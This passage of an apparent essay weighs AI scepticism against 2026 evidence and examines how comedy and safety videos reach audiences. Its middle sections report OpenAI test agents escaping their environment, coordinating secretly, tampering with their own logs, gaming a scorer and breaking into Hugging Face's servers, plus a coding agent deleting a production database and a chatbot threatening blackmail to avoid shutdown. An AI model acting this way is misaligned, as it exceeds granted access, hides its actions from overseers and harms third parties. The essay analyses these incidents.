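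A larger problem is that METR's time horizon leaves out much of what real work requires. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete 50 per cent of the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised, and a 50 per cent success rate would be too low for most jobs. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can usually score. Most office jobs have neither, and nor would an attempt to take over the world. The measurements refute the claim that AI can do very little, but they don't show that it can do a whole job.

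### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack. These agents are language models that can act on a computer, for example by running programs. During the test, agents broke out of the environment OpenAI had set up for them and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives a timeline based on OpenAI's report, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 7 and 8 July, agents that were stuck on the test found a way to leave each other messages, and within three hours more than 50 had joined in. Over the next two days, some agents assigned hundreds of others different ways to cheat, including tampering with the logs of their own activity. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and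 by the next day the agents had run code on dozens of its servers.

METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, all supposedly isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to Ingram, METR's team spent a week at OpenAI's offices and needed other AI agents to get through the material.

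At first, people thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack that way in July. METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring program worked. In either case, they were pursuing a good score, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face to get one.

Other incidents came to light around the same time. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported similar trouble with Meta's agents. Earlier in the year, according to Audible's podcast description *When Coding Agents Go Rogue*, a coding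 agent deleted a company's entire production database in nine seconds. That agent was not a superintelligence, and Conover could reasonably cite it as broken technology, but the deletion shows that a product can be both bad at its job and dangerous to the people who use it.

### Was it just bad engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf, who had complained about the missing evidence in Anthropic's Mythos announcement, told the television programme Amanpour and Company that "rogue" machines were the wrong story. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy both excuses OpenAI and advertises its models. Observational Epidemiology's *Carl Brown explains why being an AI developer is the best job* reports Brown's similar view that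 OpenAI made rookie mistakes and Hugging Face did about as badly.

They may well be right about the engineering, and it makes sense to hold OpenAI responsible, since software can't be punished. But bad engineering only explains why the agents could get out. GPT-4 would have been harmless in the same badly built test, because it couldn't have found the way out, organised hundreds of copies of itself and broken into another company. Khlaaf's account is about who is to blame, and it doesn't support Conover's claim that AI is weak.

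Newport devoted part of an episode to whether the attack revealed capabilities that nobody knew AI had. It may not have revealed any. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the attack as a serious case of misalignment, but grants that AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. A specialist who knew both facts might not have been surprised, though someone who had learned about AI from a 2023 video would have been.

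Some people denied that anything had really happened. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the disclosure had split opinion, and one Bluesky user told Platformer that it was "basically a marketing pitch". Platformer's columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. The timeline supports Newton. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

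Another Bluesky user objected that a statistical system has no intent, so the only intent came from the prompt. Evans made a similar point in 2023, when he called AI more a paintbrush than a painter. The objection may be philosophically correct, but a paintbrush doesn't take unauthorised steps to produce the picture the painter asked for. The extinction argument requires only that systems pick actions by their results, and the July agents did that whether or not they intended anything.

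As the argument predicts, they also pursued a score instead of what OpenAI wanted the score to measure, gathered resources and hid what they had done. However, OpenAI had told them to hack, which makes the attack much less surprising than one by, say, a translation program. Nobody has reported that they tried to hurt anyone, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what was happening.

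### The sceptics' best evidence

A sceptic who stops calling AI "barely functional" still has good evidence to cite, much of it about reliability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time.

AI also seems to increase finished work much less than it increases activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of large companies were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per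 cent a year earlier, but the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

AI's ability to do research matters especially because the fastest routes to superintelligence involve AI that improves AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have just answered a question may judge other answers harshly. But they were also best placed to notice a bad answer, and the result suggests that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what was worth finding.

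All this is decent evidence that AI will transform the economy more slowly than its sellers promise. It is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because unreliability matters much less to an attacker than to an employer. If an agent succeeds one time in a hundred, a company that gives it 700 jobs will get about seven done. But an attacker who uses it to make 700 independent attempts to break into one system has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

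Real agents aren't independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but agents can also raise it by sharing what works. In 80,000 Hours' account of the July attack, one agent made a breakthrough and hundreds more then joined.

Unreliability counts against some versions of the extinction argument. A plan to take control of the world secretly would have many steps, and a mistake at any of them could expose it. If each of 100 steps had a 99 per cent chance of going right, the whole plan would work only 37 per cent of the time. So a sceptic can fairly say that a system with today's failure rate would probably get caught, as the July agents eventually did. How much reassurance this offers depends on how fast the failure rate falls.

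### Bubbles and dangerous technology

The financial case against AI is also a separate argument. The industry has spent far more since Zitron made that case on Conover's show in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. Revenue has grown quickly too, though investors may still have paid too much. According to Audible's description, OpenAI had missed its revenue targets in the spring, but Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) suggests that September was much better, if its unnamed sources are right.

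In August the podcast *Pod Save America* asked whether AI was "set to destroy the world" or might "all just be a bubble" (Crooked Media, *AI Apocalypse... Now?*, 2026). AI could be both dangerous and a bubble. In a bubble, investors pay more for something than its future profits will justify. This can happen because the product is useless, or because its makers can't charge enough for a powerful one. Many British investors lost their savings on railways in the 1840s, but the trains still ran. AI companies could likewise build extremely capable systems and then undercut one another until none made money.

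A crash also would not undo what the companies had already made. The chips would still work and might sell cheaply, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model would still have it. Headgum conceded this in its description of Conover's episode with Mollick.

A crash would probably slow AI progress, because training larger models costs a great deal and investors who had just lost a fortune would be reluctant to fund the next one. If superintelligence needs many more years of heavy spending, a long slump could delay it and give researchers more time to work on alignment. However, a company running out of cash might cut its safety staff first. Zitron's view of the finances is therefore relevant to when dangerous AI might arrive, but it gives no reason to think such AI is impossible.

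### Ability and power

In 2023, Conover argued that AI can't threaten anyone because it can't do much. New results have largely refuted this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better. They claim that ability isn't power, because people decide what a system may control. A chess program that improved a hundredfold would still have no power outside chess. Another record on METR's chart doesn't refute their claim, because it shows only greater ability.

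The Hugging Face attack bears more directly on this question, though it offers some support to both sides. OpenAI never gave its agents power over Hugging Face's servers, but the agents took it. This counts against the view that AI systems have only the power people deliberately give them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also include power that people fail to keep from a system, and they would say that a badly secured test fits that description. If Khlaaf is right that ordinary precautions would have been enough, the July attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is an engineering problem with known solutions.

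The incident damages their confidence that companies will use those solutions. OpenAI knew it was testing agents that could hack, has more money and expertise than nearly any other firm, and had published a policy on dangerous cyber capabilities. Even so, it didn't identify its escaped agents until about nine days after the attack began. A hospital or a small bank will not do better. Several such failures at the leading laboratories in one year look more like the normal standard of care than bad luck.

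To refute outright the claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous, a system would have to keep control of something important after competent people had tried to take it back. Nothing reported in 2026 comes close. But such evidence might come too late to act on, so governments will have to decide how much to rely on the claim while it is still unrefuted. The best available test is probably whether limits on weaker systems hold as the systems improve, and the record so far is mixed.

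Conover and Evans had already discussed a worry that supports this argument. When they appeared together on Zitron's podcast in January 2026, one topic, according to the description on Apple, was language models getting "read-write access to your taxes". That worry makes sense only if a mediocre program can do real damage once somebody gives it access.

### The shows since July

There is too little evidence to say whether Conover, Johnston or Evans revised his view after the July attack, or even whether each of them discussed it. In an undated news roundup, described in Headgum's *Boomers Are Wealth Hoarders, the AI Revolt, and California’s Cursed Governor’s Race*, Conover and Brian Merchant discuss "the growing cultural rejection of AI (whew!)". This suggests how Conover feels about AI's popularity, but not what he now thinks AI can do, since people can reject a technology because it is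 useless, dangerous or produces ugly pictures.

Some similar programmes did take the danger seriously. On 4 September *What A Day*, a left-leaning daily news podcast, interviewed Nate Soares about the recent AI hacks (Crooked Media, *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI*, 2026). The show notes linked to his book and gave the telephone number for Congress. Listeners whose politics overlap with those of Conover's audience therefore heard about the hacks from someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody. The interview doesn't mean that the hosts agree with Soares, and the podcast may not have dismissed the warnings before.

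Newton had been the guest on *Pod Save America* three weeks earlier. The episode's description advertises both hype and doom, and refers to AI models "learning to outsmart their creators". He wrote about the attack again in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, where he asked whether people should listen to an AI industry that was by then begging for a slowdown.

On 28 September the New Jersey radio station WFMU broadcast *Let's all ridicule AI* (Hurst, 2026), an episode of *Techtonic*, a weekly programme critical of technology. The presenter thought ridicule sometimes seemed the only reasonable response to "the insanity of AI". The show notes list a spoof advertisement for an arms company, an essay by MIT professors about surveillance on their campus, and an interview in which Nvidia's chief executive says he doesn't know his own phone number. Most of the jokes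 are about the people who make or buy AI, and would work equally well if the machines were extremely powerful.

*The Daily Show*, which has a far larger audience, ran a segment on AI on 16 November. BetoMedia (2026) reposted it in *Maybe we don't need A.I. after all*, writing in the caption that people had managed without AI before and could again, and that AI needed regulation "NOW!" The caption shows only what one admirer took from the segment, but that admirer saw no conflict between thinking AI unnecessary and wanting the government to regulate it immediately.

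## How many people the shows reach, and with what effect

The size of these shows' audiences is hard to establish. In February 2023, Conover (2023) wrote on his website that his first two video essays had drawn "millions of views in just a few days" and added half a million subscribers to his YouTube channel. He therefore probably had at least half a million subscribers when he released "A.I. is B.S." about two months later. But the first two essays were not about AI, and neither Conover's post about "A.I. is B.S." nor Harrison Dupré's coverage of it included a view count.

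The figures for *Some More News* are firmer. *Some More News YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), published by vidIQ, a company that sells tools to YouTubers, lists 920,000 subscribers on 16 June 2025 and about 182 million views across 401 videos. That is roughly 455,000 views per video, though a few big hits can pull the average well above what most episodes get. In the 30 days before that date, the channel posted around 11 videos and drew about 2.5 million views, including views of older videos, so the new ones averaged at most about 230,000 each. Based on these figures, a reasonable but rough guess for the AI episode of June 2023 is a few hundred thousand YouTube views.

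Podcast audiences are even harder to estimate, because networks rarely publish download counts for single episodes. Under the advertising industry's usual rules, a download counts once a device has fetched about a minute of audio, even if nobody plays it.

### Views, viewers and believers

Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count* explains that YouTube leaves closed accounts and spam out of its totals. The totals still include people who subscribed but lost interest years ago. On the busiest day of that month in 2025, the *Some More News* channel's videos together got about 213,000 views, less than a quarter of its subscriber count.

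View counts also don't equal the number of viewers, since some people watch twice and others watch together. The counts can change even when the audience doesn't. Geerling reported in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* that views of his new videos fell sharply in August 2025 while likes and revenue held steady, and that many other YouTubers saw the same thing. This is one reason to be careful when comparing totals from June and December 2025.

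A view can be very short, and a person who watches a whole video may disagree with all of it. The best evidence on how long people watch comes from those who take the extinction warnings seriously.

### Videos about extinction

AI in Context is a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and wants more people to work on risks from AI. Its first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", dramatises the *AI 2027* scenario. Its second is about the day in 2025 when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself MechaHitler. The table gives view counts for both videos, taken from 80,000 Hours (2025). It also gives view counts for other videos connected with the campaign against superintelligence, taken from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

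| Video | Views | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" | 8.9 million | December 2025 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | 2.7 million | December 2025 |
| The channel Species on a chatbot that considered blackmail | 10 million | April 2026 |
| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million | April 2026 |
| Episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI | 1.8 million | April 2026 |
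| Another YouTube video ControlAI paid for | 1.6 million | April 2026 |

In a later post, 80,000 Hours reported that "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" had passed 10 million views and the MechaHitler video 3 million.

"We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" and the *Some More News* episode are both scripted essays and so comparable in form, but it would be misleading to compare one side's biggest hit with the other's average. 80,000 Hours had expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. Conover's first two essays also reached millions, and the best episodes of *Some More News* presumably got far more than 455,000 views. Still, extinction warnings can attract a YouTube audience at least as large as that of a typical episode of a show that mocks them.

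People watched an average of 29 per cent of AI in Context's hit, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", which is about nine and a half minutes per view and 1.4 million hours in total. vidIQ puts the average *Some More News* video at 47 minutes. If its viewers also watch 29 per cent, an average episode gets about 100,000 hours, far less than the hit. But all the show's videos together would have had about 41 million hours, roughly thirty times as much as the hit. The 29 per cent comes from a different channel, so the totals for *Some More News* could easily be out by a factor of two. Still, the show reaches many of the same people every week, while only about 2 in 100 views of AI in Context's hit led to a subscription.

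Interviews need to be compared separately from produced videos, because a host can record an interview in an afternoon, while AI in Context spent nine weeks on its first video. Green's conversation with Soares is most naturally compared with Conover's conversation with Narayanan and Kapoor, but neither the Inquirer nor Headgum gives view counts for them. The two sides share at least one expert, Steven Adler. Conover interviewed him in December 2025, and he was a technical adviser on AI in Context's third video, which sets out the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

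### Who pays for the videos

Conover says fear of superintelligence is a sales pitch. Some of those who warn about superintelligence now buy advertising for their warnings. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the group paid people with bigger audiences. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make videos and other material about AI safety, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen content creators on condition that 60 per cent of their work was about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

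This is marketing, but not for AI companies: some of the groups involved want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, and political funds backed by Meta and figures from OpenAI are campaigning against them. Viewers should still know who paid. Green labelled his *SciShow* episode as sponsored, and he interviewed Soares, Bernie Sanders and critics of AI hype on his personal channel without payment.

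Drew Spartz, who runs Species, has better evidence than most critics that fear attracts attention. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly at first. It took off after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. Critics could fairly point out that Anthropic supplied the material, though there's no sign that the new title led anyone to subscribe to Claude.

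### Newspapers, guests and picket lines

Conover's AI video also reached people who never watched it, through articles about it. Harrison Dupré told Futurism's readers that it "goes pretty hard" and quoted the lines about fear being a distraction. She noted that not everyone would accept his view of chatbots, then cited a serious researcher in his support, François Chollet, who was worried about what a hype bubble might do to the field. Jalopnik covered the part about self-driving cars, so its readers would have learned that Tesla had misled people but may not have heard anything about extinction. GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video* recommended the video to readers who follow films and games.

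The hosts also share audiences by appearing on one another's shows. In 2023 Conover discussed the technology hype cycle on *Factually!* with the well-known video essayist Dan Olson. In January 2026 he joined several episodes of Zitron's podcast, some of them with Evans, that each ran more than two hours. Another episode featured Evans's colleague Garrison Davis. According to the episode descriptions on Apple, they discussed products such as a barbecue "powered" by AI agents and very slow laundry robots. Listeners who follow all these people hear them agree repeatedly, and adding up the shows' audiences counts those listeners several times.

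The writers' strike gave Conover his largest platform of 2023, though mostly for a different message. Brian Merchant, the columnist who had accused OpenAI of profiting from fear, quoted him at length in an article about the strike's causes. Jacobin profiled him, and Time put him on its list of rising leaders that September. Gallup found in August that 72 per cent of Americans sympathised more with the writers than with the studios. But the union was asking for better pay and limits on studios' use of AI, so millions of people could have supported it without hearing the claim that extinction warnings were marketing, and some supporters presumably feared extinction themselves.

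### What people worry about

Most videos about AI aren't part of this dispute at all. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total. Videos in which people embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one, and the largest group of them consisted of memes and visual effects. The newsletter then sorted the opposing videos by topic and weighted each topic by views:

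| Topic of videos opposing AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Lost jobs | 13% |
| General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Extinction | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

These videos discuss stolen art much more than extinction. That fits badly with the idea that extinction has crowded out other complaints, at least on these two platforms. It also suggests that Conover's complaint about companies "stealing the work of real people" has spread further than his complaint about extinction warnings, although others made it too. The marketing charge isn't a listed topic, but the listed shares add up to only 81 per cent, so it may be in the rest. AI models did the sorting, and the sample includes only videos that matched chosen keywords. As one reader of the newsletter pointed out, it also records what creators said, not how their viewers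 reacted.

Opinion research finds a similar order of concerns. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. This finding is more credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred a different one. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found 71 per cent of Americans concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

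People can rank extinction last and still worry about it. In April 2023, a little under half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in mid-2025 around four in ten did. Neither the comedians nor the campaigners seem to have changed that share much, though they may have pushed it in opposite directions, or news about AI may have mattered more than either.

Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center reported in November 2025 that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Views differ more by age. In the same year, Pew found that 61 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 65 and over. On extinction, 70 per cent of Trump voters and 60 per cent of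 Biden voters thought AI could threaten humanity's future, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023.

None of these surveys seems to have included a question about whether AI companies issue warnings to sell their products, so nobody knows how many people believe they do, or how many got the idea from a comedian.

David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. That is probably not the main cause, since extinction comes last on the public's list of worries.

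### Whether videos change minds

No published study measures how these shows' AI episodes affected viewers' beliefs, but research on similar material suggests they could have had some effect.

The closest experiment, by Chmel, Kim, Marshall and colleagues, ran from August to December 2024, around the American election. They recommended five progressive-minded social media creators to Americans aged 18 to 45 and paid some participants for doing well in quizzes about what those creators posted. Participants with this incentive moved towards more liberal policy positions if their creators discussed politics. Creators who mostly posted about other things had a larger effect *per political video*, and participants trusted them more. That is encouraging for someone like Conover, who interviews experts on Wikipedia and plastic as well as on AI. But these participants had a financial incentive to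 keep watching. People who choose to watch a left-wing comedy show may already agree with it, which leaves less room to persuade them.

Comedy may matter less than the video format. Young and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 525 people to different versions of a fact-check and found that video corrected false beliefs better than an article did. Adding jokes did not clearly make the video more effective. In an earlier experiment with routines by professional comedians, Nabi and colleagues (2007) found that humour made people argue back less but also made them discount the message as only a joke. Conover's viewers might enjoy hearing that superintelligence is a "tech bro fantasy" without changing their estimate of the danger.

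Brewer and McKnight tested a John Oliver segment on climate change in which a crowd of scientists on stage outnumbers a few sceptics. Students who watched it became more convinced that global warming was happening and that most scientists thought so. The effect was strongest among those least interested in science. A comedian can therefore teach people what experts believe, as Oliver did with climate scientists, who largely agree. AI researchers disagree about extinction, but Conover's choice of guests could convince an audience that they agree.

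Comedy can also get people to act. In 2014 Oliver asked viewers to send the Federal Communications Commission their opinions on internet regulation, and the agency received tens of thousands of comments within days. It adopted stricter rules the following year. Nobody can say how much Oliver influenced that decision.

The people who make extinction videos face the same problem and have tried harder to measure their influence. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, multiplied viewing time by scores for audience and message quality, then divided by cost. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objected that viewing time is a poor measure of whether people act, which is what campaigners want. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its hit video, including staff time, and thinks an hour of watching might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of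 an hour spent reading its website. It says it has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. Some viewers clearly weren't persuaded, and complained in the comments that language models are just "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent, much as Conover had told his own viewers two years earlier.

Green has heard more of the extinction argument than almost any viewer. He has interviewed Soares, accepted sponsorship from ControlAI and told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. In April 2026 he told the Inquirer that he took all the views seriously, but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".
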